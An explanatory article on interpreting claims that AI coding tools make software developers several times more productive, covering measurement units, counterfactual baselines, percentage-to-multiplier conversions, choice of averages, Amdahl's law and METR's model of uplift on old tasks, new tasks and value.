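# How to interpret claims that AI makes software developers "2x" or "10x" more productive

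## What a claim of "2x" or "10x" says

Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write working software from a description in ordinary language. Since 2021, companies have turned them into tools for professional programmers. Many users say these tools make them "2x" or "10x" as productive, meaning that they get two or ten times as much done. Such figures appear in blog posts, earnings calls and academic papers, and range from a net slowdown to a hundredfold gain. Much of this variation arises because people use "productive" to refer to several different quantities.

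In *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) estimated a gain of 2x to 5x on the parts of the job that involve typing code, which he said is a small portion of the work. In May 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told investors that some team members had become "two, 10, even 100 times more productive", according to the news site TechCentral.ie. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, reported a smaller gain in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), saying that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. Researchers report even lower numbers. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), cites a field experiment by Cui and colleagues in which developers with AI finished 26% more tasks a week, and a 2025 trial by the research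 organisation METR in which AI slowed developers down by 19%.

These numbers hardly contradict one another, because they mostly describe different things. A programmer could type code five times faster and still finish only slightly more work in a week. Li gave an average over Meta's engineers, whereas Prince spoke of particular people, and neither executive said what their company had counted. Cui and colleagues counted how many tasks developers finished, while METR measured how long tasks took.

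### Output divided by input

Productivity is output divided by input, but software output has no agreed unit. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, including the time a task takes, the number of changes a developer submits, and the developer's own opinion. A typical study used about five. The studies differed so much in design and measurement that the reviewers judged it infeasible to combine the results into one statistical estimate.

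Even within one company, the measured increase can depend heavily on what is measured. Salesforce, which makes business software, compared April 2026 with April 2025. Completed work items per developer had risen 50.8%. Merged pull requests per developer had risen 79% (a pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues review before merging it). A machine-learning score that Salesforce uses to gauge the value of the code, not just its volume, had risen 151.3%, about three times as much as completed work items. Salesforce treats this score as its most important figure, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check because it depends on how a model grades code.

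A multiplier may also count improvements in code quality. In *how i became a 5x engineer with claude code*, a programmer puts the gain at about 1.5x in time to deliver results, and at 3x to 5x when also counting the better code written in the same time. Both answers can be honest, but the larger one holds only for readers who value the extra quality as highly as the programmer does. Another popular figure, the share of code that AI writes, does not measure output per person. Google reported in the same list that AI was generating 30% of its new code and that engineering velocity had increased by an estimated 10%.

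On the input side, most people have human working time in mind. Output per hour of human work is labour productivity. Company figures such as Meta's come close to it but are per engineer and not per hour, so longer working days would raise them as well. Labour productivity also leaves out what the AI costs. To include that, one divides output by total cost, wages and AI bills together. Suppose AI multiplies a worker's output by L, and the employer spends A on AI for every W it spends on the worker. Output per dollar then changes by a factor of

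L ÷ (1 + A/W).

If a developer costs $15,000 a month (a figure chosen here for illustration) and a $200 monthly AI subscription doubles their output, output per dollar is still 1.97 times what it was without AI. Heavy use of coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and run code with little human input, can cost far more. Michels and colleagues describe three developers on the OpenClaw project who kept about a hundred agents running to review every pull request, issue and commit. Their bill for thirty days was $1,305,088.81, which they defended as the deliberate cost of an aggressively automated workflow. At the assumed $15,000 a month, each developer would have to produce about 30 times as much as without AI for output per dollar to break even. The project could therefore raise output per developer while lowering output per dollar.

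### The older "10x engineer"

Long before language models, programmers talked about the "10x engineer", someone ten times as productive as a colleague. The idea goes back to a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. They designed their experiment to test whether programmers debug faster online, at a terminal that responds at once, or offline, submitting a job and waiting two hours for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze, then debugged one online and the other offline.

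The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. The ratios for writing the code were 16 to 1 and 25 to 1. Sackman and colleagues remarked that individuals typically differed by an order of magnitude, and readers remembered that long after the question of terminals had stopped mattering.

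The 28 to 1 ratio is weak evidence because it compares the two extremes of a group of twelve, and half of that group had debugged the algebra program offline, with waiting time counted in their hours. Butler Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, had already criticized an earlier paper on the experiment for not considering what its numbers meant. According to the blog Shape of Code, the ratio spread anyway after it appeared in the 1968 paper, which was published in a widely read journal.

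"10x with AI" instead compares one person using a tool with the same person working without it. The experiment behind the 1968 paper measured both the differences between people and the effect of a tool. People differed by as much as 28 to 1, while Sackman and colleagues estimated that working online made debugging 50 to 300 percent faster. The differences between people were so large that the tool's effect reached conventional statistical significance only after the researchers adjusted for each programmer's coding skill.

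The same problem affects comparisons between developers who use AI and developers who do not, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. Li told investors that "power users" of AI coding tools at Meta had increased their output by 80% in a year. Those engineers chose to become power users, and some may have been improving faster than their colleagues anyway.

### From autocomplete to agents

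The tools behind the claims have changed as well. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested the next lines of code while the programmer typed. Chatbots let programmers ask for a short piece of code and paste it in, and from 2023 editors such as Cursor let them describe a change and review the AI's edit in place. Coding agents followed in 2024 and 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and tries again until it succeeds or gets stuck. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents could hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that in March 2024 its Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

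A number measured at one stage is therefore weak evidence about the next. The often-repeated finding that Copilot makes programmers 55% faster comes from a 2022 experiment in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a small web server, a task of about two hours. The experiment tested only autocomplete, on that one exercise. Averaging old and new studies doesn't help either, because, as Michels and colleagues point out, the studies that found gains and those that found losses mostly tested different generations of tools.

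A productivity multiplier can change with the tools even when the person and the unit of measurement stay the same. In a log published on hamy.xyz in July 2026, one senior engineer reported averaging 7 pull requests a week before agents, 12 with early agents and 20 with the current workflow. The engineer could have claimed 1.7x at the end of 2025 and nearly 3x half a year later. Pull requests vary in size, so neither figure is a clean measure of work done, but the difference is reason enough to ask when any multiplier was measured and with which tool.

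### The half of the sum that nobody observed

Every multiplier compares what a person or firm produced with AI to what they would have produced in the same period without it. Researchers call the second quantity the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a developer describes adding a new capability in four days, guesses that it would normally have taken two months, and calls this a gain "on the order of 10X". The two months are a guess about learning an unfamiliar algorithm and software library. Such guesses can easily be off by half in either direction, which would make the gain anything from 5x to 15x. The developer was also astounded by how this task went, and concedes that things do not always go so well.

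Careful wording can at least make the counterfactual clear. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Meta's 30% has a looser baseline, the beginning of 2025, when many developers were already using AI. In a 2024 survey of about 39,000 developers, cited by Michels and colleagues, three quarters already used it. Li also attributed most, but not all, of the growth since the beginning of 2025 to AI agents.

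Studies differ mainly in how they estimate what would have happened without AI. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so those without it can stand in for the counterfactual. This is the strongest design, but its estimates can still be imprecise. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers in three organisations, and their estimated gain of 26% had a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so anything from roughly 6% to 46% is plausible.

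In a before-and-after comparison of firms, economists measure how output changes when firms adopt AI and compare that with the change over the same months at firms that have not yet adopted it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this for 718 firms and found that only part of the gains in coding carried through to the firms' software output. The method works only if output at early and late adopters would have followed the same trend without AI.

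In a survey, people estimate their own gain by comparing how long their work takes with how long they remember or imagine it taking without AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools improved over that time. Developers may have been using the saved time to correct AI output, or they may have grown used to the tools and forgotten how long things took before. The percentages are consistent with either explanation. Wittig and colleagues also found that results based on opinion are largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results include many more neutral and negative findings.

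In a log analysis, researchers or companies count events that software records automatically, such as merged pull requests or hours spent in review. The counts are exact, but there is no record of the same months without AI, so the analyst has to choose a comparison. Salesforce, for example, used the previous April.

### Five questions to put to the number

Anyone who meets a claim of "2x" or "10x" can ask what unit it is in, since a multiplier, a percentage increase and a number of hours saved are not interchangeable. It matters which work the figure covers, the typing or the whole job, and who estimated it, by measurement or by guess. One also needs to know what the comparison is: the same person without AI, the same firm last year, or somebody else. And there is the matter of what counted as output. Put to four of the claims above, the questions get these answers:

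| Claim | Unit | Work covered | Estimator | Comparison | Output counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Multiplier, 2x to 5x | Typing code | The programmer himself | Himself without AI | Not specified |
| Prince, in TechCentral.ie | Multiplier, 2x to 100x | Not specified | The chief executive | The same staff earlier | Not specified |
| Li, for Meta | Percentage increase, 30% | All engineering | The company | Beginning of 2025 | "Output", undefined |
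| Cui and colleagues, in Michels and colleagues | Percentage increase, 26% | A developer's weekly tasks | Researchers | Developers without AI, assigned by chance | Completed tasks |

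## Multipliers, percentage increases and time saved

Suppose a task takes a developer ten hours without AI and five hours with it. The developer now works at 2x, gets 100% more done per hour and saves 50% of the time. All three figures describe the same change, and people often quote one without saying which they mean. Confusing them can double the apparent gain. For example, a 50% increase in output per hour, misread as a 50% time saving, looks like a 100% increase.

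Write T0 for the time a task takes without AI and T1 for the time it takes with AI. Then:

- multiplier: m = T0 ÷ T1
- percentage increase in output per hour: 100 × (m − 1)
- share of time saved: 1 − 1/m

The multiplier is the ratio of a developer's speed with AI to their speed without it. A developer who needs T0 hours per task without AI and T1 hours with it finishes 1/T0 and 1/T1 tasks an hour, respectively, so the multiplier m is T0 ÷ T1. The percentage increase counts only the added output, so it is (m − 1) × 100. The time saved, as a share of T0, is (T0 − T1) ÷ T0, which equals 1 − 1/m. Conversely, an increase of p percent is a multiplier of 1 + p/100, and a saving of a share s is a multiplier of 1 ÷ (1 − s). These conversions hold only if the task and the quality of the result stay the same, and if both times measure the same thing, normally hours of human work.

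| Multiplier | Percentage increase | Time saved | A ten-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84x | −16% | −19% (19% more time) | 11.9 hours |
| 1.2x | 20% | 17% | 8.3 hours |
| 1.5x | 50% | 33% | 6.7 hours |
| 2x | 100% | 50% | 5 hours |
| 3x | 200% | 67% | 3.3 hours |
| 10x | 900% | 90% | 1 hour |

For small gains, it hardly matters whether a person quotes the increase in output per hour or the time saved. At 1.05x, output per hour rises 5% and time falls 4.8%. The gap widens as the gain grows, because time saved cannot exceed 100%, while output can rise without limit. On a ten-hour task that the developer was going to do anyway, 2x saves five hours, 10x saves nine hours, and 100x saves nine hours and 54 minutes. The 10x multiplier is five times as large as the 2x multiplier but saves only 1.8 times as many hours.

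Large multipliers are also sensitive to small errors in counting time. At 10x, the ten-hour task takes one hour. If the developer forgot to count thirty minutes spent checking the AI's code, the task took an hour and a half, and the multiplier drops to 6.7x. The time saved drops only from 90% to 85%. Someone who knows their hours roughly can therefore state the percentage of time saved with some confidence, but not the multiplier.

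### Wordings with two readings

"200% as productive" means 2x, but "200% more productive" means 3x, because the 200% is added to the original output. "200%" alone could mean either, and some people write "200% more" when they mean double.

People sometimes restate 2x as a 200% increase, but doubling is a 100% increase. A 200% increase is 3x, which overstates the original claim by half. The same mistake turns 10x into a 1,000% increase, or 11x, which overstates the claim by a tenth. The mistake always adds 1 to the multiplier, so it distorts modest claims most. For example, 1.2x becomes a 120% increase, or 2.2x.

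"2x faster" nearly always means twice as fast. But since "20% faster" means the old speed plus 20% of it, a reader could take "2x faster" to mean the old speed plus twice the old speed, which is 3x. Writing "twice as fast" avoids the ambiguity.

"50% faster" is harder to interpret because it is commonly used to mean either 50% more speed or 50% less time. With 50% more speed, the multiplier is 1.5x and a ten-hour task takes six hours and forty minutes. With 50% less time, the multiplier is 2x and the task takes five hours. The gap widens quickly as the percentage rises, so "90% faster" means 1.9x if it refers to speed and 10x if it refers to time.

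METR (2026) reported "a speedup of -18%" for a group of developers who had returned for a second experiment. METR meant that tasks took 18% less time with AI, which is a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x. Read literally, the phrase would mean a slowdown to 0.82x.

The minus sign comes from the definition in METR's first trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) divided the expected time with AI by the expected time without it and subtracted 1. On that scale, −50% means half the time, or 2x, and +100% means twice the time, or 0.5x. The researchers usually dropped the sign and wrote "speedup" or "slowdown" instead. In a footnote, they called this "a mild abuse of language", since both words refer to rates and their figure is a change in time.

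Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts announcing that METR had found an "18% productivity boost". METR's estimate was an 18% cut in time, which would be a 22% boost in productivity. Bowley's more serious objection was that METR itself considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Even taken at face value, the estimate was imprecise. METR's interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, which is equivalent to a multiplier between 1.61x and 0.92x.

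### Converting published results

To convert a published percentage, readers first need to know whether it describes time or output. The headline often doesn't specify, and then they can tell only from the underlying numbers.

In the 2022 experiment on GitHub Copilot, developers with the tool took 71.17 minutes on average and those without it took 160.89. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, described the result as "55.8% faster". The time fell by 55.8%, so the multiplier is 160.89 ÷ 71.17, or 2.26x, and output per hour rose by 126%. Peng and colleagues later mistakenly call this "a 55.8% increase in productivity", which would be only 1.56x. Readers who have seen only the headline are likely to make the same mistake.

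The slip also affects one of their conclusions. Participants estimated on average that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by 35%, which Peng and colleagues called an underestimate compared with 55.8%. If participants meant output, the 35% should be compared with 126%, and they underestimated the tool far more than the paper suggests. If they meant time saved, 35% is equivalent to 1.54x and the comparison with 55.8% is fair. The paper describes the survey question both as how much faster participants had been and as their percentage gain in productivity, so it is unclear which they meant.

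Converting time saved to a multiplier also changes how uncertain a result looks. Peng and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% for the reduction in time, nearly symmetric around their estimate of 55.8%. As a multiplier, that interval runs from 1.27x to 9.1x. It excludes no effect but is consistent with anything from a modest gain to a very large one.

When tasks take longer, the multiplier is 1 divided by 1 plus the percentage increase in time. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. Output per hour therefore fell by 16%, not 19%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, which gives a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.76, or 1.32x. Confusing extra time with lost output makes little difference at 19%, but a task that takes 100% longer has a multiplier of 0.5x, not zero.

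Readers who compare unconverted figures can also rank studies in the wrong order. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in a paragraph that lists tasks completed "55.8 percent faster", an Anthropic customer with "2x faster execution", and a "19% increase in completion time". The 55.8% result converts to 2.26x, so it is larger than the 2x result, though most readers would rank it lower. In their survey of earlier work, Becker and colleagues set Copilot's "56%" speedup beside Weber and colleagues' finding of a 65% increase in the rate at which developers met task requirements. The 65% is a change in output, so it converts to 1.65x, well below Copilot's 2.26x.

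Some percentage reductions in time shouldn't be converted into productivity multipliers. Kumar and colleagues studied 300 engineers at one company and found that the time to get a pull request through review fell by 31.8%. That makes reviews 1.47 times as fast, but much of a review's duration can be waiting, and a shorter wait doesn't mean that anyone did less work. Over the same study, the volume of code shipped rose 28%, or 1.28x. The first figure measures elapsed time and the second measures lines of code, and neither measures output per hour of work.

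### Sixteen people at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a staff survey that is easy to misread. Sixteen members of the technical staff gave estimates of the "productivity uplift" from the model that ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

The card doesn't define the unit, but the figures must be percentage increases. They can't be time saved, because nobody can save 700% of their time. They can't be output as a percentage of the old level either, because the median of 100% would then mean no change and the lowest answer would mean a 70% loss of output. Adding the original 100% gives multipliers from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x and a median of 2x.

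A 152% increase means 2.52x, so a reader who takes it for 1.52x cuts the reported gain to about a third of its size. The median increase is 100%, or 2x, and the same mistake would turn it into 1x, which is no gain.

These are rough personal estimates from a survey mainly meant to find out whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace such a researcher after three months of better tooling. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the five who thought it likely or already possible, because several of their other answers didn't fit that view. For instance, some had given very low estimates of their own uplift. It found that all five had either been thinking of an easier or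 different threshold or had become more pessimistic, and it recorded the result as 0 of 16.

The card describes no similar check on the uplift estimates. If a third of respondents could misjudge or misunderstand a fairly concrete question about replacing a colleague, some may well have understood "uplift" differently from the rest.

Survey estimates also depend on who is asked. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, and called the resulting estimates "more modest" than those from earlier surveys of its heaviest users. It noted that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use a model are poorly placed to judge it. A change in the average from one survey to the next may therefore reflect different respondents rather than a different model.

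With so few people, one answer can also change the mean a lot. If all sixteen gave an estimate, the one person who said 700% contributed more than a quarter of the total, and the mean without that answer would be about 115%.

### Which average

A team's average multiplier depends heavily on how one calculates it. Take three developers, two of whom gain nothing from AI while the third becomes ten times as productive:

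| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 | 4x |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 1 × 1 × 10 | 2.15x |
| Median | middle value of 1, 1 and 10 | 1x |
| Whole team, equal work beforehand | 3 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.1) | 1.43x |

The median speedup is 1x because the typical developer gained nothing. For a fixed amount of work, the team's speedup is 1.43x. If each of the three developers had 100 hours of work before AI, the team needed 300 hours. With AI it needs 100 + 100 + 10, or 210 hours, and 300 ÷ 210 is about 1.43, the harmonic mean of the three speedups.

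The arithmetic mean applies if the hours stay fixed and the work does not run out. Each developer again works 100 hours. Two of them produce what they did before and the third produces ten times as much, so the team's output rises from 300 units to 1,200, which is 4x. This requires the third developer to have work waiting that would have taken 1,000 hours at the old speed, all of it as valuable as the first 100 hours' worth. Few developers have such a backlog, so for most teams 4x is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

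The unit used in a survey question can implicitly determine which of these two averages is reported. Answering accurately, the three developers would say that AI saves them 0%, 0% and 90% of their time, an average of 30%, which converts to 1.43x. If asked instead how much more they produce, they would say 0%, 0% and 900%, an average of 300%, which converts to 4x.

The geometric mean multiplies n values together and takes the nth root, which suits ratios. If AI doubles one person's speed and halves another's, the arithmetic mean of 2x and 0.5x is 1.25x, which suggests a gain, while the geometric mean is 1x, or no change. The geometric mean also keeps one very large answer from dominating the result. However, it generally doesn't correspond to any total of hours or output that a manager could check.

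Computer engineers met this problem when comparing machines, and the textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* gives an example. Computer A runs one program in 1 second and another in 1,000, while computer B takes 10 seconds and 100. B is ten times slower on the first program and ten times faster on the second, so the machines are equal by the geometric mean. But A needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and B needs 110, which makes B 9.1 times as fast. They would take the same total time only if someone ran the short program a hundred times as often as the long one. If AI speeds up a developer's small tasks but not the large ones, or the reverse, the geometric mean will likewise misrepresent the hours saved.

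Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Opus 4.6 and again about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but reported different kinds of average. The Opus 4.6 figure, 2.52x, is an arithmetic mean, while the Mythos Preview figure, "on the order of 4×", is a geometric mean. An arithmetic mean is always higher than the geometric mean of the same answers, unless all the answers are identical, so the 59% difference between the two figures does not reliably measure the rise in reported uplift.

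Anthropic did not publish the sixteen individual answers, but their range, mean and median limit the possible values of their geometric mean. It is highest, about 2.3x, if most answers lie close together, and lowest, about 2.0x, if they bunch at the extremes. On a like-for-like comparison, reported uplift therefore rose by between 70% and 100%, not 59%.

Even that corrected figure doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Different people may have answered, and the staff who rated Mythos Preview compared it with having no AI, whereas the Opus 4.6 card gives no baseline. It is also unclear what the 4x multiplies. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that the figure could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings. It could also mean that the tasks people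 now do with AI would take four times as long without it, which is a much weaker claim if they wouldn't have done some of those tasks without AI.

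## Which work the multiplier is measured over

Faster coding speeds up the whole week by less, because meetings and other work take as long as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the gap. If AI speeds up a share s of the original working time by a factor b, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/b).

To see why, call the original time 1. The work that AI doesn't affect still takes 1 − s. The rest took s and now takes s/b. The new total is (1 − s) + s/b, and the multiplier is 1 divided by that total.

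Suppose coding fills 30% of a developer's week. If AI makes coding 5 times as fast, the week's work as a whole gets done 1.32 times as fast. If AI makes coding 10 times as fast, the overall figure is 1.37x. Even if code appeared instantly, the other 70% of the work would remain, so the multiplier could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43x. Anyone who claims 10x for a fixed list of work implies that AI has sped up more than 90% of it. If AI helped with 95% of the list, it would have to make that part 19 times as fast to reach 10x overall.

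Once b is large, the result depends more on s than on b. At b = 10, raising s from 30% to 50% lifts the multiplier from 1.37x to 1.82x, which no increase in coding speed could do if s stayed at 30%. But s is often a guess. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) surveys studies of AI's economic effects and finds that the researchers in many of them would prefer to weight tasks by the time they take, but lack the figures and use other task attributes as stand-ins.

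A speedup also raises output only if the worker spends the saved time on more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes another possibility, that people do the same tasks with less effort and take the saved time as leisure on the job. Workers are then better off, but standard productivity figures don't change. The paper also finds that a single task typically accounts for about 70% of the time a user saves. Amdahl's law limits gains most when they come mainly from one part of the job.

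### Half the day, before AI or after

Readers can easily put the wrong share into Amdahl's law, which uses the share of time the work would take without AI. In a study of its own staff's coding sessions, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at 4x, and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the day contains 20 hours' worth of work and the total uplift is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5x. A reader who instead uses coding's share of the actual day, which is half, gets 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4), or 1.6x.

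Amdahl's law uses the share of time that coding took before AI, whereas METR's four hours are the time coding takes now. If the day's tasks had been the same before AI, coding would have taken 16 of 20 hours, so s = 0.8 and Amdahl's law also gives 2.5x.

Now suppose that coding took half the day before AI and still takes half. The developer must be doing different work, since four hours of coding now produce four times as much code. The developer would finish the old day's work 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the new day's work would take 2.5 times as long without it. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much more useful the new day's work is.

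### Old tasks, new tasks and value

*Formal Uplift* (2026), by METR economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, puts these three quantities into one model. In the model, a person has a fixed number of hours and divides them among tasks to produce the most value, which can be profit, papers written, or anything else the person wants to maximize. For each task, let t0 be the hours it takes without AI and t1 the hours it takes with AI. Let x0 be how much of the task the person would do if AI were unavailable, and x1 how much they do when it is available. The symbol Σ means a sum over all tasks, and u is the value of the whole set.

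- uplift on old tasks: Σ t0·x0 ÷ Σ t1·x0
- uplift on new tasks: Σ t0·x1 ÷ Σ t1·x1
- uplift in value: u(x1) ÷ u(x0)

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could finish a pre-AI day's work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer today's work would take without AI. Both measure speed, but over different sets of tasks. METR explains in a companion note that the new tasks are whatever the person chooses to do knowing that AI is an option, so they can include work that doesn't involve AI, such as the same meetings as before.

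To put numbers on this, take an eight-hour day and call the code that a developer writes in an hour without AI one unit. Call an hour of other work one unit too. Before AI, the developer spends four hours on each and produces four units of each. AI then cuts the time for a unit of code to 15 minutes. The developer still codes for four hours and now produces 16 units of code, plus the same four units of other work. For value, take the square root of code times other work:

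| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | (4 + 4) ÷ (1 + 4) | 1.6x |
| Uplift in value | √(16 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 2x |
| Uplift on new tasks | (16 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) | 2.5x |

With this value function, the value is zero if the developer writes no code or does no other work, such as design or talking to users. Doubling both the code and the other work doubles the value, but so does quadrupling the code while the other work stays the same. The best plan is to split the hours evenly however fast coding becomes, which is why the developer in the example still codes for half the day.

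### Why value lies between the two speeds

Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. They assume that AI makes no task slower, that people allocate their time to maximize value, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. These bounds also depend on people judging correctly how much AI speeds up each task, because otherwise they will choose the wrong tasks.

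The lower limit on the gain in value is 1.6x, because the developer can always do more of everything in the old proportions. With AI, the old day's work takes five hours instead of eight. If the developer spent the remaining three hours on the same mix of work, the day would produce 6.4 units of code and 6.4 units of other work. That is 1.6 times as much of each as before, so it is worth 1.6 times as much. A developer who chooses a different mix must expect it to be worth at least as much as this one.

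The upper limit depends on how long the new day's work would take without AI, which is 20 hours. In an eight-hour day without AI, the developer could do 40% of each task, worth 40% of the new value. The developer could have spent the old days that way and chose not to, so the old days must have been worth at least 40% as much as the new ones. The gain in value is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5x.

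The same argument appears in the economic theory of price indices, where the price of a good corresponds to the hours a task takes. When prices fall, a statistician can measure the benefit to a household by pricing either the goods it used to buy or the goods it buys now. Using the old purchases understates the benefit because it ignores the household's switch to goods that became cheaper, while using the new ones overstates it because the household would not have bought as much of those goods at the old prices. METR credits this result to A. A. Konüs, who published it in 1924 in his work on measuring the true cost of living.

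### How wide the range can get

When AI makes half of the work twice as fast, the distinction hardly matters. In the same example, the multiplier would be 1.33x on the old tasks, 1.41x in value and 1.5x on the new tasks. METR also works through a more extreme case. An engineer needs one hour to write a document and five hours to write a pull request, and AI cuts the pull request to one hour. With the same value function, the engineer spends half of each day on each kind of work, so daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. The multiplier is then 1.67x on the old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on the new tasks.

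The range widens quickly as the speedup grows:

| AI's speedup on half the day | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x | 5.5x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 50.5x |

The column for old tasks follows Amdahl's law. Only half of the original time is sped up, so the gain can never reach 2x. The gain in the column for new tasks has no upper limit. If coding gets 100x faster, two developers with the same working day could report gains of almost 2x and 50x, depending on which tasks they measure over.

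Developers who estimate how long their recent work would have taken without AI are estimating the uplift on new tasks, the ones they chose with AI available. METR suspects that Anthropic staff answer the company's productivity surveys this way, which would mean their answers overstate the gain in value. Experiments can produce a figure between the uplift on new tasks and the uplift on the tasks developers would have chosen without AI. METR notes that developers in its own trials probably didn't choose tasks purely as they would have before AI or purely as they would with it.

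### Whether more code makes up for less of something else

The value column depends on the square root, and another function would give other numbers. Four months before the formal model, Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, worked out how much the choice matters. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At ε = 0 the two are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one is useless. As ε grows without limit they become perfect substitutes, and a person may as well do only the faster one. If s is the share of time before AI, output rises by a factor of

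((1 − s) + s·b^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1)).

At ε = 0 the formula is Amdahl's law. As ε approaches 1, it approaches b^s, which for s = 0.5 is the square root from the example. With perfect substitutes it becomes b, because everyone moves all their time to the task that AI speeds up.

Cunningham calculated the percentage increase in output for several cases:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.1x speedup on half of the time before AI | 5x speedup on a tenth of the time before AI | 5x speedup on a tenth of the time after AI |
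|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10.0% | 400.0% | Not possible |

When the speedup is small, the gain is the same in nearly every row, so you don't need to know the elasticity. But a 5x speedup on work that originally took a tenth of the time could produce a gain of anywhere from 9% to 400%, depending on the elasticity.

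The last column shows the opposite pattern because people change how they spend their time when AI speeds up a task. If tasks are complements, people spend less time on the faster task. A task that fills a tenth of the day now must therefore have filled much more of it before, and the gain on it was large. If tasks are substitutes, people spend more time on the faster task. A task that fills a tenth of the day only because AI sped it up was a small part of the job before, so the total gain is modest.

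The shares of time before and after AI can therefore be used to calculate the elasticity, and then the gain in value. In the running example, coding takes half the day in both periods. Within this family of functions, the share stays the same only when ε = 1, so the 2x value uplift follows from these shares. But few developers have records of how they spent their time before AI, and Cunningham warns that the elasticity may not be constant for large speedups.

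The multiplier can depend heavily on which work it is measured over, as one of Cunningham's examples shows. Suppose five minutes a day with ChatGPT produce literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours, a speedup of roughly 100x. The day now seems to contain 16 hours of work, so the uplift on new tasks is about 2x. If literature reviews also took five minutes a day before ChatGPT, the elasticity is 1 and the formula gives a value uplift of only 1.05x. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up work that substitutes for other work, including fact checks and charts that people would otherwise skip. He also guesses that the effective gain is far below a doubling.

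### From eight times the code to a gain in value

The same functions can turn a measured increase in output into an estimate of value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in an analysis METR published as a personal opinion, applied this increase to a researcher who had spent half of their time coding and whom AI helped with nothing else. At an elasticity of 1, the researcher's total output would be multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

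Other elasticities hardly change the uplift. If coding and other research are complements, with ε = 0.5, people will have cut back their coding time, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. The time freed for other research gives an uplift of 2.75x. If the two are substitutes, with ε = 2, people will have moved most of their time into coding, so a 4.8x speedup is enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift is 2.91x. They can't be perfect complements here, because other research would then have kept the amount of code from more than doubling.

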